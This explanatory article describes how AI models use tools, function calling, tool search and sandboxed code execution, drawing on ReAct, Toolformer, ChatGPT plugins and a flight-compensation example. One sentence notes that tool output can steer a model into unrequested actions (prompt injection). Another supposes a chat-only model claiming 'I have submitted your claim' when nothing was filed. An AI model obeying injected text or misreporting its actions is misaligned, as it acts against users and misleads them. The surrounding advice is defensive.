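# How tools, code execution and computer use let AI models act on what they know

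## What a chat-only model can and cannot do

A large language model is a neural network that continues text. It computes how likely each possible next piece of text is, adds one, and repeats. In products such as ChatGPT, a person types a question and the model's continuation serves as the answer. Since 2023, developers have also connected models to other software, so that the generated text can start a web search, run a program, change a calendar or click a button on a screen. These connections are called tools, and a model with none of them is chat-only. The version of ChatGPT that most of the public had used by early 2023 was chat-only. Most assistants on sale in 2026 come with some tools switched on, so the term now describes a setup chosen by a tester or a cautious company more than it describes a product.

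### What training leaves behind

A model handles text as tokens, which are short chunks, often a word or part of one. During training, a program runs the model over an enormous body of text and adjusts its parameters, the numbers inside it, so that the actual next token gets a higher probability. For a text of tokens x₁ … xₙ, training lowers the sum of −log P(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁) over all t. Each term is large when the model gave the actual next token a low probability. Developers then train the model further on example conversations and on ratings of its answers, after which its continuations read like an assistant's replies.

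The model usually gets a fact right when thousands of pages repeat it. Because its parameters are not an archive of documents, it may lack a detail that appeared only once, or garble it in equally fluent prose. The parameters also hold methods, such as how to lay out a letter of complaint or how to write a program that measures the distance between two cities.

A model's training cutoff is the date its training data ends. When OpenAI first opened ChatGPT to outside software in March 2023, the chatbot's knowledge stopped at September 2021, according to Tech Newsday's *OpenAI launches web plugins for ChatGPT* (2023). The gap was about eighteen months. Newer models have later cutoffs, but some gap always remains because building and testing a model takes time, and the gap grows for as long as the model stays in service.

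The context window is the amount of text, counted in tokens, that a model can take in at once. It holds the developer's instructions, the conversation so far and any documents the user pastes in. The model can use anything in it, including information about events after its training cutoff and facts that aren't on any public page, so a patient user can make up for much of what a chat-only model lacks by supplying information by hand. But ordinary use doesn't change the model's parameters, so the pasted material is gone in the next conversation unless someone supplies it again.

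### From text to action

OpenAI's *ChatGPT plugins* (2023), the launch post for add-ons that linked the chatbot to other software, said that the only thing a language model could do out of the box was "emit text". The text might contain useful instructions, but something else had to follow them. In early 2023 that was generally a person, who copied the suggested code into another window, ran it, and pasted any error message back into the chat.

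An affordance is something a system's surroundings let it do. The psychologist James Gibson coined the word for what an environment offers an animal. It also suits AI models, because their affordances come from the setup around them, not from their parameters. The same model can send email in one product and only draft it in another.

The software that supplies the affordances is the harness. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, uses "agent harness" for the software that turns a model into an agent by processing inputs, managing the model's requests to use tools, and returning the results. Anthropic treats "scaffold" as a synonym, but Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* uses "scaffolding" for the instructions, tool descriptions and output format that the model follows, and "harness" for the running loop that calls the model, handles its tool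 calls and decides when to stop. Anthropic's broader sense is more useful for discussing what a model can do in a given setting, since a change to either part can alter the result.

The loop itself has a name too. OpenAI's *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, an account of the company's coding agent, places the agent loop at the heart of every AI agent. In outline it runs like this:

1. The harness gathers the instructions, the user's request and a description of the available tools into the context window.
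2. The model generates text, which is either an answer or a request to use a tool.
3. If it is a request, the harness carries it out and adds the result to the context window.
4. The model reads the enlarged text and generates again, until it produces a final answer or the harness calls a halt.

A chat-only model stops after the first two steps. A user who runs the suggested code and pastes back the output is doing the harness's job, but more slowly than the harness would.

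Researchers can measure how much tools help by running the same model on the same tasks with and without them. The tool gain is the score with tools minus the score without. If a model completes 55 of 100 tasks with tools and 40 without (invented figures), the gain is 15 percentage points. The gain depends on the model, the harness and the tasks. The same model with the same tools may have a very different gain if the tasks are filing letters rather than writing them.

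### A late flight from Barcelona to Berlin

Suppose a passenger flies from Barcelona to Berlin in November 2026, arrives four hours late, and wants the compensation due under EU law. The passenger describes this to a chat-only model.

A well-trained model can give the general rule on compensation for delayed flights. According to the Council of the EU's *Air passenger rights*, a passenger who arrives more than three hours late may be entitled to €250 for a flight of up to 1,500 km, €400 for a longer flight within the EU, and €600 for the longest flights to or from elsewhere. The model can add that the passenger need not be an EU citizen, and it can warn of the main exception. Under the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EC) No 261/2004* (2004), which sets these sums, an airline does not have to pay if it proves that extraordinary circumstances caused the disruption and that no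 reasonable measure would have avoided it.

Broad training has an advantage here over a quick look at the statute. The 2004 regulation grants compensation for cancelled flights and denied boarding. For delays it provides only meals, hotel rooms, phone calls and, after five hours, the option of a refund. The right to money for a late arrival comes from the EU Court of Justice's 2009 Sturgeon judgment. The European Parliament and Council's *PE-CONS 39/1/26 REV 1* (2026), the agreed text of a recent reform, acknowledges this in its preamble. Someone who read only the regulation could conclude that the passenger is owed no compensation. A model whose training data included years of commentary on the case would probably get this right.

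Finally, the model can draft a firm, polite claim letter that cites the regulation and asks for payment, with blanks for the passenger's name, flight number and booking reference. Beyond that, four separate gaps keep the model from solving the passenger's problem.

The model can't establish whether the rule still holds. The rule could plausibly have changed, because EU institutions had argued over a reform since 2013. Travel Tomorrow reported in June 2026 that the European Commission's proposals had included a €500 cap and a four-hour threshold, and a passenger who is four hours late is exactly at that threshold. Parliament and the Council kept the old threshold and amounts. The amending act dates from 16 September 2026 and is listed as Regulation 2026/2202 in EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database. UnserTirol24's *Neue EU-Regeln für Flugreisende ab Oktober 2027* (2026) reported that the act entered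 into force on 22 October but applies only from 23 October 2027. The earlier rules govern flights until then.

The old answer is still correct for this passenger, but a model with a 2025 cutoff would be right only by luck, because its training data would include the dispute but not the outcome. A later cutoff brings different errors. *Air passenger rights reform* (Heinz, 2026), a Euronews article from July, gave mid-2027 as the start of the new rules, and a model whose training stopped that month could state that date without qualification. The timing will matter to later passengers because the reform adds a deadline. According to the European Parliament's *Air passenger rights* (2026), they will have nine months from departure to submit a claim, and the airline will then have thirty days to pay or justify a refusal. A model's parameters don't show whether a rule still stands or lawmakers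 changed it last week, but a web search can.

**Private facts.** The blanks in the letter are for facts that no public page contains, and some of these can affect whether the passenger has a claim. The 2004 regulation requires a confirmed reservation and excludes passengers who travel free or at a reduced fare that isn't available to the public, so an airline employee on a staff ticket might have no claim. Whether the flight was "four hours late" also depends on the ticket. The reform's preamble counts the delay from the arrival time on the passenger's ticket or, if the airline rescheduled the flight at least fourteen days ahead, from the time on the reissued ticket. The passenger can paste the booking confirmation into the chat. Otherwise the model needs a connector, an authorised link to the mailbox or account where the confirmation is stored.

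**Exact computation.** Barcelona and Berlin are roughly 1,500 km apart, close to the threshold between €250 and €400 in compensation. The regulation uses the great circle distance, the shortest path over the earth's surface. For these airports, that distance is within a few kilometres of the threshold, so an error of half a per cent, about 7 km, can put the flight in the wrong band and cost the passenger €150. A chat-only model generates digits the same way it generates words, by predicting likely continuations. Current models can write out a long calculation line by line and often get it right, so the gap is narrower than it was in 2023. But a chat-only model has no calculator, and it must also rely on its parameters for the airport coordinates. With code execution, the model writes the formula as a program and a computer does the arithmetic.

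A chat-only model cannot change anything outside the conversation. It can write "I have submitted your claim", but the airline's records will be unchanged. To file the claim, the model needs a tool that can send or change information as well as read it. This could be a function that sends an email, a link into the airline's claims system, or computer use, in which the model operates an ordinary website through screenshots, mouse actions and keystrokes.

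OpenAI described much the same limits in its 2023 release. It wrote that some information was "too recent, too personal, or too specific" to be in the training data, and it offered a web browser, a tool for searching a user's own documents, a Python interpreter for calculations, and connections to outside services that could act on a request. The browser could fetch pages but not submit forms, so a model using it could have read the airline's claims page but not filed a claim. Code in the interpreter had no internet access.

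### Knowing how and being able to

Air passengers' compensation claims show how far apart knowing a rule and benefiting from it can be. Citing the European Consumer Organisation, Heinz reports that only 38 per cent of passengers eligible for compensation exercise their rights and that 22 per cent ultimately benefit. Ignorance explains part of this. In a survey by the claims agency AirHelp, 79 per cent of passengers did not know their rights, and a chat-only model could help those people a good deal. The drop from 38 to 22 per cent is harder to put down to ignorance, because anyone who filed a claim knew that claiming was possible. Heinz attributes it to slow procedures, confusing websites and airlines that stretched the meaning of "extraordinary circumstances". These figures don't measure how a model would fare, but they suggest that learning the rule is easier than getting the compensation.

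An examiner testing a model has to choose whether to measure what it can explain or what it can do. The examiner can ask how to claim compensation for a late flight and check the answer against the law, or give the model a mailbox and a copy of the airline's website and then check whether a correct claim is in the system. Anthropic makes this distinction in its guidance on evaluating agents, using the example of a flight-booking agent. The agent may end by saying that it has booked the flight, but the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the database.

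A model that does well on the written question may still do badly on the practical task. The written question usually includes the relevant facts, while in the practical task the model has to find them, and to notice that the booking confirmation shows a different arrival time from the one the passenger remembers. Errors also accumulate. If filing a claim takes ten steps and a model gets each one right 95 per cent of the time, independently of the others, it gets through all ten with probability 0.95¹⁰, or about 60 per cent. Real steps aren't independent, and a model that notices a mistake can go back, so the true figure could be higher or lower. Some steps, such as finding the right button, waiting for a page to load or recognising that a form has rejected an entry, also require skills that a written question about passenger rights doesn't test.

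The prediction can also fail in the other direction. A model that misremembers the threshold would lose marks on the written question, but with a search tool it could look the threshold up and file a correct claim. A chat-only model scores zero on filing however well it knows the law, so the tool gain on that task equals the model's score with tools.

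## How a tool call turns generated text into an action

The passenger from Barcelona can't claim anything until someone establishes when the plane reached Berlin. A model can look up the arrival time with a tool call, which is structured text that names a function and gives its arguments, the values the function needs. The harness reads this text and runs the function.

### One call from start to finish

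The developer begins by describing the function. In the format of OpenAI's *Function calling*, the company's current guide for developers, a definition has a name, a description of when and how to use the function, and a schema that lists the arguments and the type of value each one takes. A definition for an invented flight-data service might look like this in JSON, a common text format for structured data:

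```json
{
  "type": "function",
  "name": "get_flight_arrival",
  "description": "Returns scheduled and actual arrival times of a past flight.",
  "parameters": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": {
      "flight_number": {"type": "string"},
      "date": {
        "type": "string",
        "description": "Local departure date, YYYY-MM-DD"
      }
    },
    "required": ["flight_number", "date"],
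    "additionalProperties": false
  },
  "strict": true
}
```

The harness sends this definition to the model along with the passenger's question. It is simply more text in the context window, in a syntax that OpenAI trained its models to read, and OpenAI bills for it as input. If the passenger has given a flight number and a date, the model can generate a request (slightly simplified here):

```json
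{
  "type": "function_call",
  "call_id": "call_01",
  "name": "get_flight_arrival",
  "arguments": {"flight_number": "XY1234", "date": "2026-11-12"}
}
```

The `call_id` is a label for matching the result to the request, because one reply can contain several calls.

So far nothing has happened outside the conversation. The harness parses the request, and a well-designed harness checks that the function exists, that the arguments fit the schema and that this user has permission to see the data. Then it runs the function, which is ordinary code that the developer wrote. That code might log in to an airline database with a password that is never shown to the model.

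Suppose the function returns a scheduled arrival of 14:10 and an actual arrival of 18:10. The harness adds both times to the context under the same label and runs the model again, with the definition, the question and the request still in place. The model can now write that the flight was four hours late, or it can make another call, perhaps to fetch the booking.

A function that emails the claim to the airline works in the same way. The model can generate this request just as easily, but the email is sent when the harness runs it. Because execution is a separate step, the developer can require a person to approve the call first. OpenAI's *Function calling and other API updates* (2023), the post that introduced the feature, advised developers to ask the user for confirmation before a call sends an email, posts something online or makes a purchase. It also advised using information only from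 trusted tools, since text in a tool's output can steer the model into actions the user didn't ask for (prompt injection).

### ReAct and Toolformer

The idea predates tool calling as a product feature. In *ReAct*, Yao, Zhao and colleagues (2022) got PaLM-540B, a Google language model with 540 billion parameters, to act without further training. They put a few solved examples in its context window, each mixing thoughts about what to do next, actions written as commands, and observations of what came back. Given a new problem, the model continued the pattern. Software carried out each command and inserted the real observation before the model went on. In the question-answering tests, the model could use three commands, which opened a Wikipedia page, found a phrase on it, or finished with an answer.

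ReAct enlarges an agent's usual set of actions, A, to A ∪ L, where L is everything expressible in language. An item from L, called a thought, does not affect the outside world or return an observation, but it stays in the context and so influences later choices.

The clearest gain came in ALFWorld, a text game in which the player does household chores such as finding a sheet of paper and examining it under a lamp. The model completed 71 per cent of 134 games with the best of six ReAct prompts and 48 per cent with the worst. With the thoughts deleted from the examples in those prompts, its best result was 45 per cent.

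On HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from at least two articles, ReAct with access to Wikipedia got 27.4 per cent right, while the same model reasoning step by step with no tool got 29.4 per cent. Yao and colleagues examined a sample of the failures and found that invented facts accounted for 56 per cent of them without the tool and none with it. The model with the tool failed in other ways, such as repeating the same step or getting nothing useful from a search. A combined method, which fell back on repeated unaided reasoning when ReAct ran out of steps, got 35.1 per cent right, compared with 33.4 per cent for repeated unaided reasoning alone.

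Researchers disagree about why ReAct worked. *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) attributes the ALFWorld results to how closely the examples resembled the test problems, and reports that changes as small as substituting synonyms hurt performance. If that is right, the 71 per cent result still shows that a model can operate an outside environment through text, but it is weak evidence that the written thoughts helped.

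Training can make a model less dependent on examples in the prompt. Yao and colleagues trained smaller versions of PaLM on 3,000 successful ReAct transcripts. On HotpotQA, the trained 8-billion-parameter version beat every prompting method they tried on the 62-billion-parameter version.

*Toolformer* (Schick, Dwivedi-Yu and colleagues, 2023) describes a way for a model to learn from ordinary text when a tool is worth using. The researchers started with GPT-J, an open model with 6.7 billion parameters, and gave it a few examples of calls to each of five tools: a calculator, a calendar, a Wikipedia search, a translator and a question-answering system. GPT-J then proposed places to insert calls in a large collection of web text. Software ran every proposed call, and a filter kept those whose results made the following words easier to predict.

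The filter used the same sum that ordinary training lowers, but only over the next five tokens and with most weight on the nearest. Write L⁺ for this sum, the loss, when the call and its result stand in front of the text. Write L⁻ for the loss with no call, or with the call but no result, whichever is smaller. The filter kept a call only if

L⁻ − L⁺ ≥ τ

for some chosen threshold τ. Take a sentence saying that 400 of 1,400 participants, or 29 per cent, passed a test. A calculator call placed just before the "29" returns 0.29, which makes the next token much easier to predict, so the call is likely to survive. Schick and colleagues then trained GPT-J on the same text with the surviving calls written in. When the finished model wrote a call, the software paused it, ran the tool, inserted the result and let it continue, much as a harness does today.

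On ASDiv, a set of arithmetic word problems, Toolformer scored 40.4 per cent, while GPT-3, which is about 25 times larger, scored 14.0. With tool calls blocked, Toolformer scored 14.8, so calling tools added 25.6 points. GPT-J, the model Toolformer was built from, scored 7.5, so Toolformer kept some of its improvement even without the calculator. Schick and colleagues suspect that training on so many worked calculations had improved the model's own arithmetic.

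Toolformer couldn't feed one tool's output into another, because GPT-J had proposed each call independently, so the training text contained no examples of this. The method was also inefficient, yielding only a few thousand useful calculator calls from more than a million documents. The model learned to use five specific tools, and a developer who wanted to add another, such as a flight database, would have had to repeat the process.

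### Plugins, and what replaced them

ChatGPT plugins, which OpenAI launched on 23 March 2023, removed that last obstacle by letting the model read a company's description of its own service at the moment of use. The first partners included Expedia, KAYAK, Instacart, OpenTable and Wolfram. Each invited company supplied a specification of the requests its service accepted and a short file about the plugin, with one description for people and another for the model. The user chose plugins at the start of a conversation, and OpenAI placed their documentation in the context window. OpenAI wrote that it expected open standards for such descriptions to emerge, and the Model Context Protocol later became one.

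Plugins lasted about a year. According to *Plugin Store and New Chats With Plugins*, a notice on OpenAI's developer forum, users could not start new plugin conversations from 19 March 2024 and could continue old ones only until 9 April. In a statement that KnowTechie quoted, OpenAI said the reason was the adoption of GPTs, customised versions of ChatGPT that people can build without writing code.

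Demand had been weak well before that. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Pissed Off Developers by Phasing Out Plugins for GPTs* recounts that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said in an interview that plugins lacked "product market fit", and that OpenAI later asked the publisher to take the interview down. In *ChatGPT plugins don't have PMF*, the programmer Simon Willison wrote in June 2023 that he used the browsing and code-interpreter modes daily but had not kept using any outside company's plugin. He quoted Matt Rickard's plausible explanation that people who know what they want can often get it with a few clicks on the website, while people who don't know what they want struggle to steer a chat towards it.

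Security concerns may also have contributed to OpenAI's decision to drop plugins. Researchers had told Wired that plugins could expose a user's chat history or let an attacker run code on the user's machine, and Gizmodo suggested that the more limited GPTs were partly a response to these risks. Some developers objected that they were losing functionality. OpenAI replied that GPTs had "full feature parity", as quoted in Techopedia's *The End of ChatGPT Plugins*. GPTs could still call outside services, as plugins had, through a feature called custom actions.

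On 13 June 2023 OpenAI extended the mechanism beyond ChatGPT by adding function calling to its API, the interface through which other companies' software uses its models. Developers could send function definitions with any request and run the resulting calls in their own code. OpenAI had trained two new model versions to detect when a question needs a function and to answer with JSON that fits the definition. In *OpenAI*, a blog note from the same day, Willison (2023) described this as the ReAct pattern with models trained to carry it out. Unlike Toolformer, the new models had learned to read function definitions in general, so they could use functions that didn't exist when they were trained.

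Their formatting was still unreliable. In a test with complicated schemas, that first GPT-4 version matched the schema less than 40 per cent of the time, according to OpenAI's *Introducing Structured Outputs in the API* (2024). A missing bracket or a misspelt argument name can stop a program, so developers wrote code to catch bad output and ask the model again. A new model with more training on schemas reached 93 per cent on the same test, which would still leave about seven failures in every hundred calls.

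OpenAI closed the rest of the gap by restricting what the model could generate. Its software converts the schema into a grammar, a set of rules for which strings are valid. After each token, it works out which tokens could validly come next and sets the probability of all others to zero. For example, an opening brace is valid at the start of a JSON object but not halfway through an argument's name. With this method, which OpenAI calls constrained decoding, the model scored 100 per cent.

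The setting `"strict": true` in the flight example switches this on. An older setting, JSON mode, ensures only that the output is valid JSON, which might still lack the date or contain an argument that the function doesn't accept. Strict mode supports only part of the schema language, and OpenAI rejects requests that use the rest. At launch, the output could also depart from the schema if the model refused a request, hit its length limit or made several calls in parallel.

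### Where a well-formed call still goes wrong

A perfectly formatted call can still be useless. To get the passenger's arrival time, the model has to recognise that it needs a tool, choose the right one, fill in the arguments correctly and use the result properly. It can fail at any one of these steps even if it is good at the others.

**Deciding whether to call.** A model that skips a necessary call answers from its parameters, so it might give an arrival time from an old timetable. Toolformer, a small model from 2023, often skipped calls. Under ordinary generation, it called a tool for only 8.5 per cent of the questions in WebQuestions, a set of factual questions, and scored 19.3. Schick and colleagues then let it start a call whenever a call was among its ten most likely next tokens. It called a tool for every question, and its score rose to 26.3. Toolformer did tend to skip the tool where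 it could manage without one. On a different set of facts, it scored 44.3 on the items it answered unaided, compared with an average of 34.9 when it had no tools. These results don't show how often a model of 2026 skips a call, but OpenAI still advises developers to spell out when to use each function and when not to.

When a model chooses a tool, the usual mistake is to pick a similar one, such as a function that returns the timetable instead of the actual arrival time. Current models make many such mistakes when the catalogue is large. *ToolSearcher* (Dai, Song and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 765 requests that each needed up to six functions from a catalogue of 16,464. GPT-5.5 named exactly the right set for 33.6 per cent of requests and Claude Opus 4.7 for 36.9 per cent. OpenAI and Anthropic have since released stronger models.

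If an airline passenger writes "last Thursday", the model may fill in the wrong date, and strict mode will accept it because it is still a string. OpenAI's 100 per cent figure therefore measures whether the arguments have the right form, not whether their values are correct. Developers can lower the risk of wrong values by giving the model fewer arguments to fill in. OpenAI advises using code to pass details the app already has, such as the booking on screen, and leaving them out of the schema. Where only a few values make sense, the schema can list them and exclude everything else.

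**Using the result.** Suppose the flight service gives the actual arrival in universal time and the scheduled arrival in Berlin time. A model that overlooks the difference will calculate a four-hour delay as three hours, the threshold for compensation. A model can also fail to use what it has found. In experiments by Dai and colleagues, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model with 7 billion parameters, searched the catalogue for the functions it needed. Its searches found 72 per cent of them, but its final lists included only 11 per cent.

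### Choosing from thousands of tools

The harness can put every tool definition in the context window when there are only a few, but this works less well as the list grows. According to Anthropic's *Tool search*, fifty definitions can take up 10,000 to 20,000 tokens, and the model selects tools less accurately once more than 30 to 50 are loaded. OpenAI suggests offering fewer than 20 at the start of a turn, though it calls this a soft limit. A company that connects its code repository, chat, documents, project tracker and databases can quickly exceed these numbers. Anthropic's *Introducing advanced tool use on the Claude Developer Platform* reports that tool definitions and results sometimes took up more than 50,000 tokens before the model had read the user's request.

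Long tool lists also contain more near-duplicates. A flight assistant may have only one search function, but an office assistant may have to choose between separate search functions for email, files, customers and support tickets, with descriptions that differ by a few words.

Both companies now let the model search for tools. In the procedure described in Anthropic's *Tool search tool*, the developer supplies all the definitions but marks most as deferred, so that at first the context contains only the search tool and perhaps a few frequently used functions. When the model needs another tool, it writes a query. Anthropic's software returns up to five matches by default and loads their full definitions, and the model then calls one in the normal way. In Anthropic's internal tests, tool search raised the accuracy of Claude Opus 4 from 49 to 74 per cent and of the later Claude Opus 4.5 from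 79.5 to 88.1 per cent. The newer model gained less because it was already more accurate with the full list.

Search also carries a risk, because a model can't call a function that its queries miss, and one query may not be enough. In an example from Dai and colleagues, a family planning a diving holiday in Thailand wants both dive sites and good accommodation. The first query found a dive-site function but nothing for lodging, so the model had to detect the gap and search again.

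ToolSearcher, which Dai and colleagues at Zhejiang University and the technology company Ant Group published in September 2026, is a method for training models to find the functions they need. The model can search up to eight times, sees five descriptions per search, and then lists the functions it would use. It is trained by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts each task several times and its more successful behaviour is made more likely. Dai and colleagues changed the usual training procedure in three ways.

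For the first 30 per cent of training, the model searches within a single category, such as sports or finance. The results are very similar, so the model has to pay attention to small differences. For the rest of training, it searches the whole catalogue.

Rewards go to individual searches. A search earns credit only if it finds a needed function that the attempt hadn't found before, and the amount depends on how the other attempts at the same task fared:

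advantage = (r − mean of r) / standard deviation of r

Here r is 1 if an attempt found the function and 0 if it didn't. Suppose one attempt in five finds it. The mean is 0.2 and the standard deviation is 0.4, so the successful attempt scores (1 − 0.2)/0.4 = 2. If four in five find it, each successful attempt scores 0.5. If all five do, every attempt scores 0, so training concentrates on what the model can't yet do.

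The model receives a reward for its final list only if its searches found every function the task needs. Otherwise, it could get the reward by guessing names it remembers from training.

The results below use the F1 score, 2PR/(P + R), where precision P is the share of listed functions that the task needed and recall R is the share of needed functions that the model listed. The last column gives the percentage of requests for which the model produced exactly the right list.

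| Model | F1 (%) | Exact list (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, untrained | 9.8 | 4.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B with ToolSearcher | 51.3 | 27.8 |
| Qwen3-4B, untrained | 40.8 | 16.9 |
| Qwen3-4B with ToolSearcher | 53.1 | 31.6 |
| GPT-5.5 | 56.9 | 33.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 56.0 | 36.9 |

So a model with 4 billion parameters came close to much larger ones on this task. The jump from 9.8 to 51.3 somewhat overstates the method's benefit, because the untrained 7B model was unusually bad and other kinds of reinforcement learning also helped it, with the best, GDPO, reaching 49.6. The 7B model mostly learned to use what its searches found. After training, they turned up 68 per cent of the needed functions, slightly fewer than before, but the share that reached the final list rose from 11 to 51 per cent.

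Even after training, the 4B model scored lower as the catalogue grew, from 70.0 with about 4,000 functions to 65.1 with 8,000 and 53.1 with the full catalogue. Showing it more results per search did not solve this. Its F1 was 54.0 with twenty results and fell to 41.2 with forty.

Some of the apparent errors may be harmless. In the Thailand example, the second search returned two lodging functions from different services, both named `get_top_tier_stays_filter`, and the benchmark counts only one as correct. A model that chose the other would be marked wrong even if that function would have served the family just as well.

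A better check is whether the selected functions get a job done. Dai and colleagues tested this in AppWorld, a simulated set of nine everyday apps with 457 functions that ToolSearcher's training had not covered. The 7B model chose the functions, and a separate model, GPT-5 mini, wrote and ran the code that used them. Training the 7B model raised the share of tasks completed from 13.3 to 33.4 per cent. Dai and colleagues left out the hardest tasks, and on the harder of the two remaining levels the trained model's success rate was only 18.8 per cent. They attribute part of the shortfall to training examples in which the functions mostly work independently of each other, whereas in AppWorld one call often changes the data the next one needs.

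Dai and colleagues also tested whether more reasoning would help, as it had seemed to in ReAct, and found that it mostly didn't. When the 7B model wrote a plan before each search, in both training and use, its F1 fell from 51.3 to 46.2. Turning on the built-in thinking mode of three untrained Qwen models lowered all three scores, in one case from 46.1 to 26.8. The researchers observed that the written plans often just paraphrased the request.

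## Code execution in a sandbox and on a working machine

A model that can run its own programs can write a function to measure distances instead of searching a catalogue of 16,464 functions for one. Code execution is an ordinary tool call. The model calls a function such as `run_python` with a program as its only argument, and the function returns whatever the program prints.

### The code interpreter

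OpenAI released an early version of sandboxed code execution, called code interpreter, with its plugins in March 2023. The model's programs ran in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment. OpenAI gave it some temporary disk space, capped its resources and cut it off from the internet so that a faulty program couldn't do damage outside. The session stayed open throughout the conversation, up to a time limit, so later programs could use variables and files from earlier ones. Users could also upload files and download the results.

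Suppose a traveller uploads a spreadsheet of forty flights and asks which ones arrived more than three hours late. The model writes a program that opens the file and subtracts the scheduled arrival time from the actual one. But it guessed a column name wrong, so Python stops and prints an error message. The harness returns this message to the model just as it would return a result. The model then writes a second program that lists the column names, and a third that uses the correct name.

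Besides doing exact arithmetic, the interpreter lets the model check its guesses. A chat-only model can propose a formula, but one with an interpreter can also test it on cases with known answers. The model can also use the interpreter to create files, such as spreadsheets, charts and PDFs, that the user can open in other software. OpenAI's first user studies found the tool especially useful for mathematics, analysing and charting data, and converting files between formats.

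### Measuring Barcelona to Berlin

The late passenger's flight is close to the 1,500 km line between €250 and €400. On a sphere of radius R, the great circle distance between two points with latitudes φ₁ and φ₂ and longitudes λ₁ and λ₂ is

d = 2R · arcsin √( sin²((φ₂ − φ₁)/2) + cos φ₁ · cos φ₂ · sin²((λ₂ − λ₁)/2) )

A model with an interpreter can write this as a short program, using the coordinates of the two airports and the earth's mean radius of 6,371 km:

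```python
from math import radians, sin, cos, asin, sqrt

def distance_km(lat1, lon1, lat2, lon2, radius=6371.0):
    p1, p2 = radians(lat1), radians(lat2)
    a = (sin((p2 - p1) / 2) ** 2
         + cos(p1) * cos(p2) * sin(radians(lon2 - lon1) / 2) ** 2)
    return 2 * radius * asin(sqrt(a))

print(round(distance_km(41.2969, 2.0783, 52.3667, 13.5033), 1))
```

The output is 1502.9. The two terms under the root are 0.00930 and 0.00455, which add up to 0.01385. The square root is 0.11768, its arcsine is 0.11795, and 2 × 6,371 × 0.11795 is about 1,503 km.

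That is only 0.2 per cent over the 1,500 km threshold, and the earth isn't quite a sphere. Its radius is about 6,378 km at the equator and 6,357 km at the poles. With the polar radius, the same program prints 1499.6, just under the threshold. A careful model would therefore repeat the calculation on an ellipsoid, a slightly flattened sphere. On WGS 84, the ellipsoid that GPS uses, the shortest path is about 1,504 km, so the flight is in the €400 band.

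The program's result is only as accurate as the coordinates it receives. If the model enters the coordinates of the two city centres (41.385° N, 2.173° E and 52.520° N, 13.405° E) instead of the airports, the program returns 1,499.5 km. Python raises no error, and the passenger asks for €250.

### Writing a program and running it

*PAL* (Gao, Madaan and colleagues, 2022) tested whether writing a program helps a model solve a problem even if nobody runs the program, since the model has to set out the problem in an orderly way. The test used Codex, an OpenAI model trained on code, and GSM8K, a set of primary-school word problems. Codex solved 19.7 per cent of the problems when it answered at once, 65.6 per cent when it reasoned step by step in words, and 72.0 per cent when it wrote a Python program and an interpreter ran it. When Codex wrote the program but had to work out the output itself,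 it solved only 23.2 per cent.

The program method's advantage grew when the questions contained larger numbers. Gao and colleagues made a harder version of GSM8K by replacing one number in each question with a random integer of up to seven digits. Accuracy fell to 23.1 per cent when the model reasoned in words, while the program method still reached 61.2 per cent. They also compared the written reasoning for 25 questions with and without the large numbers. The reasoning was nearly identical in 16 cases, so the model had usually understood the problem and got the arithmetic wrong.

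The model still has to know how to program. An older OpenAI model, text-davinci-001, did better when it reasoned in words than when it wrote code. Sampling several answers to the same problem can also make up for part of what an interpreter provides. Using the most common of forty answers to each problem, reasoning in words reached 78.0 per cent and programs reached 80.4 per cent.

By 2026 models could do far longer calculations in words, and school arithmetic no longer separated the two methods well. Koplow, Galanti and Poggio (2026), in *Tool Use Reduces Depth-Induced Collapse in OOD Reasoning*, a paper first released in February and later extended to newer models, built a task that can be made as long as the experimenter likes. A hidden rule turns a row of bits, each 0 or 1, into a single label:

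label = a₁M₁ ⊕ a₂M₂ ⊕ … ⊕ aₙMₙ

Each a is a bit that switches one term on or off. Each M is the product of three of the twelve data bits, so it equals 1 only when all three are 1. The symbol ⊕ means addition in GF(2), where 1 + 1 = 0. The model receives the first g terms of the rule and 32 labelled rows, and must name the three data bits in the next term. There are 220 ways to choose three bits from twelve, so a blind guess succeeds 0.45 per cent of the time.

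In all 32 rows the next term is switched on and every later one is off. The model can therefore compute the earlier terms for a row and cancel them from the label:

label ⊕ (a₁M₁ ⊕ … ⊕ a_gM_g) = M_{g+1}

For example, if the label is 1 and the earlier terms add up to 1, the new term is 0 in that row. The new term is 1 only when its three bits are all on, so the model searches for the bits that are on in every row where the new term is 1.

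Koplow and colleagues designed the task to prevent shortcuts. They drew the terms at random, so the earlier terms don't help predict the next one, and without the earlier terms the labels look almost like coin flips. As g grows, the task requires more bookkeeping but no more examples.

The researchers first tested four open Qwen3 models without tools: an "instruct" version and a "thinking" version, which reasons at length before it answers, at both 4 billion and 30 billion parameters. The smaller instruct model was at chance from the start. The others started above chance but got worse as g rose, and even the 30-billion thinking model was close to chance at g = 31. The researchers then let the models run code up to ten times per problem. The larger thinking model became nearly perfect at the greater depths, and the smaller one stayed accurate. Both instruct models improved but still declined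 with depth.

The same thing happened to much stronger models, only later:

| Terms already known | GPT-5.6 Sol, no tools | GPT-5.6 Sol, with code | Claude Opus 4.8, no tools | Claude Opus 4.8, with code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 6 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| 127 | 3 of 100 | 50 of 50 | 3 of 100 | 49 of 50 |
| 255 | 1 of 100 | 44 of 50 | 0 of 100 | 49 of 50 |

Four of GPT-5.6 Sol's six failures at the greatest depth when it could run code were server errors. At 127 terms, running code raised its score by 97 percentage points.

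A model with an interpreter also gets to write a program, look at it and revise its answer, and any of these might have produced the gain. To isolate the effect of running code, the researchers took the two thinking models after each had solved a step at g = 31 with code, and kept the whole history in the context window, including the working program and its output. They then told each model that it could no longer execute anything, gave it new examples for g = 32, and allowed one answer and three revisions. The 4-billion-parameter model got 0.2 per cent right at first and none after revising. The 30-billion-parameter model stayed at 0.4 per cent, which is what guessing would give. Having a program that solved this kind of problem in context did not help either model when it could not run the program.

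Extra computation by the model doesn't explain the result either. At g = 31, average token use was at most about 35 per cent higher with code than without, and the 30-billion models often used fewer tokens with code. Feedback mattered for the weaker model. At g = 127, the 4-billion model needed several rounds of running and repairing its program, while one run was often enough for the 30-billion thinking model.

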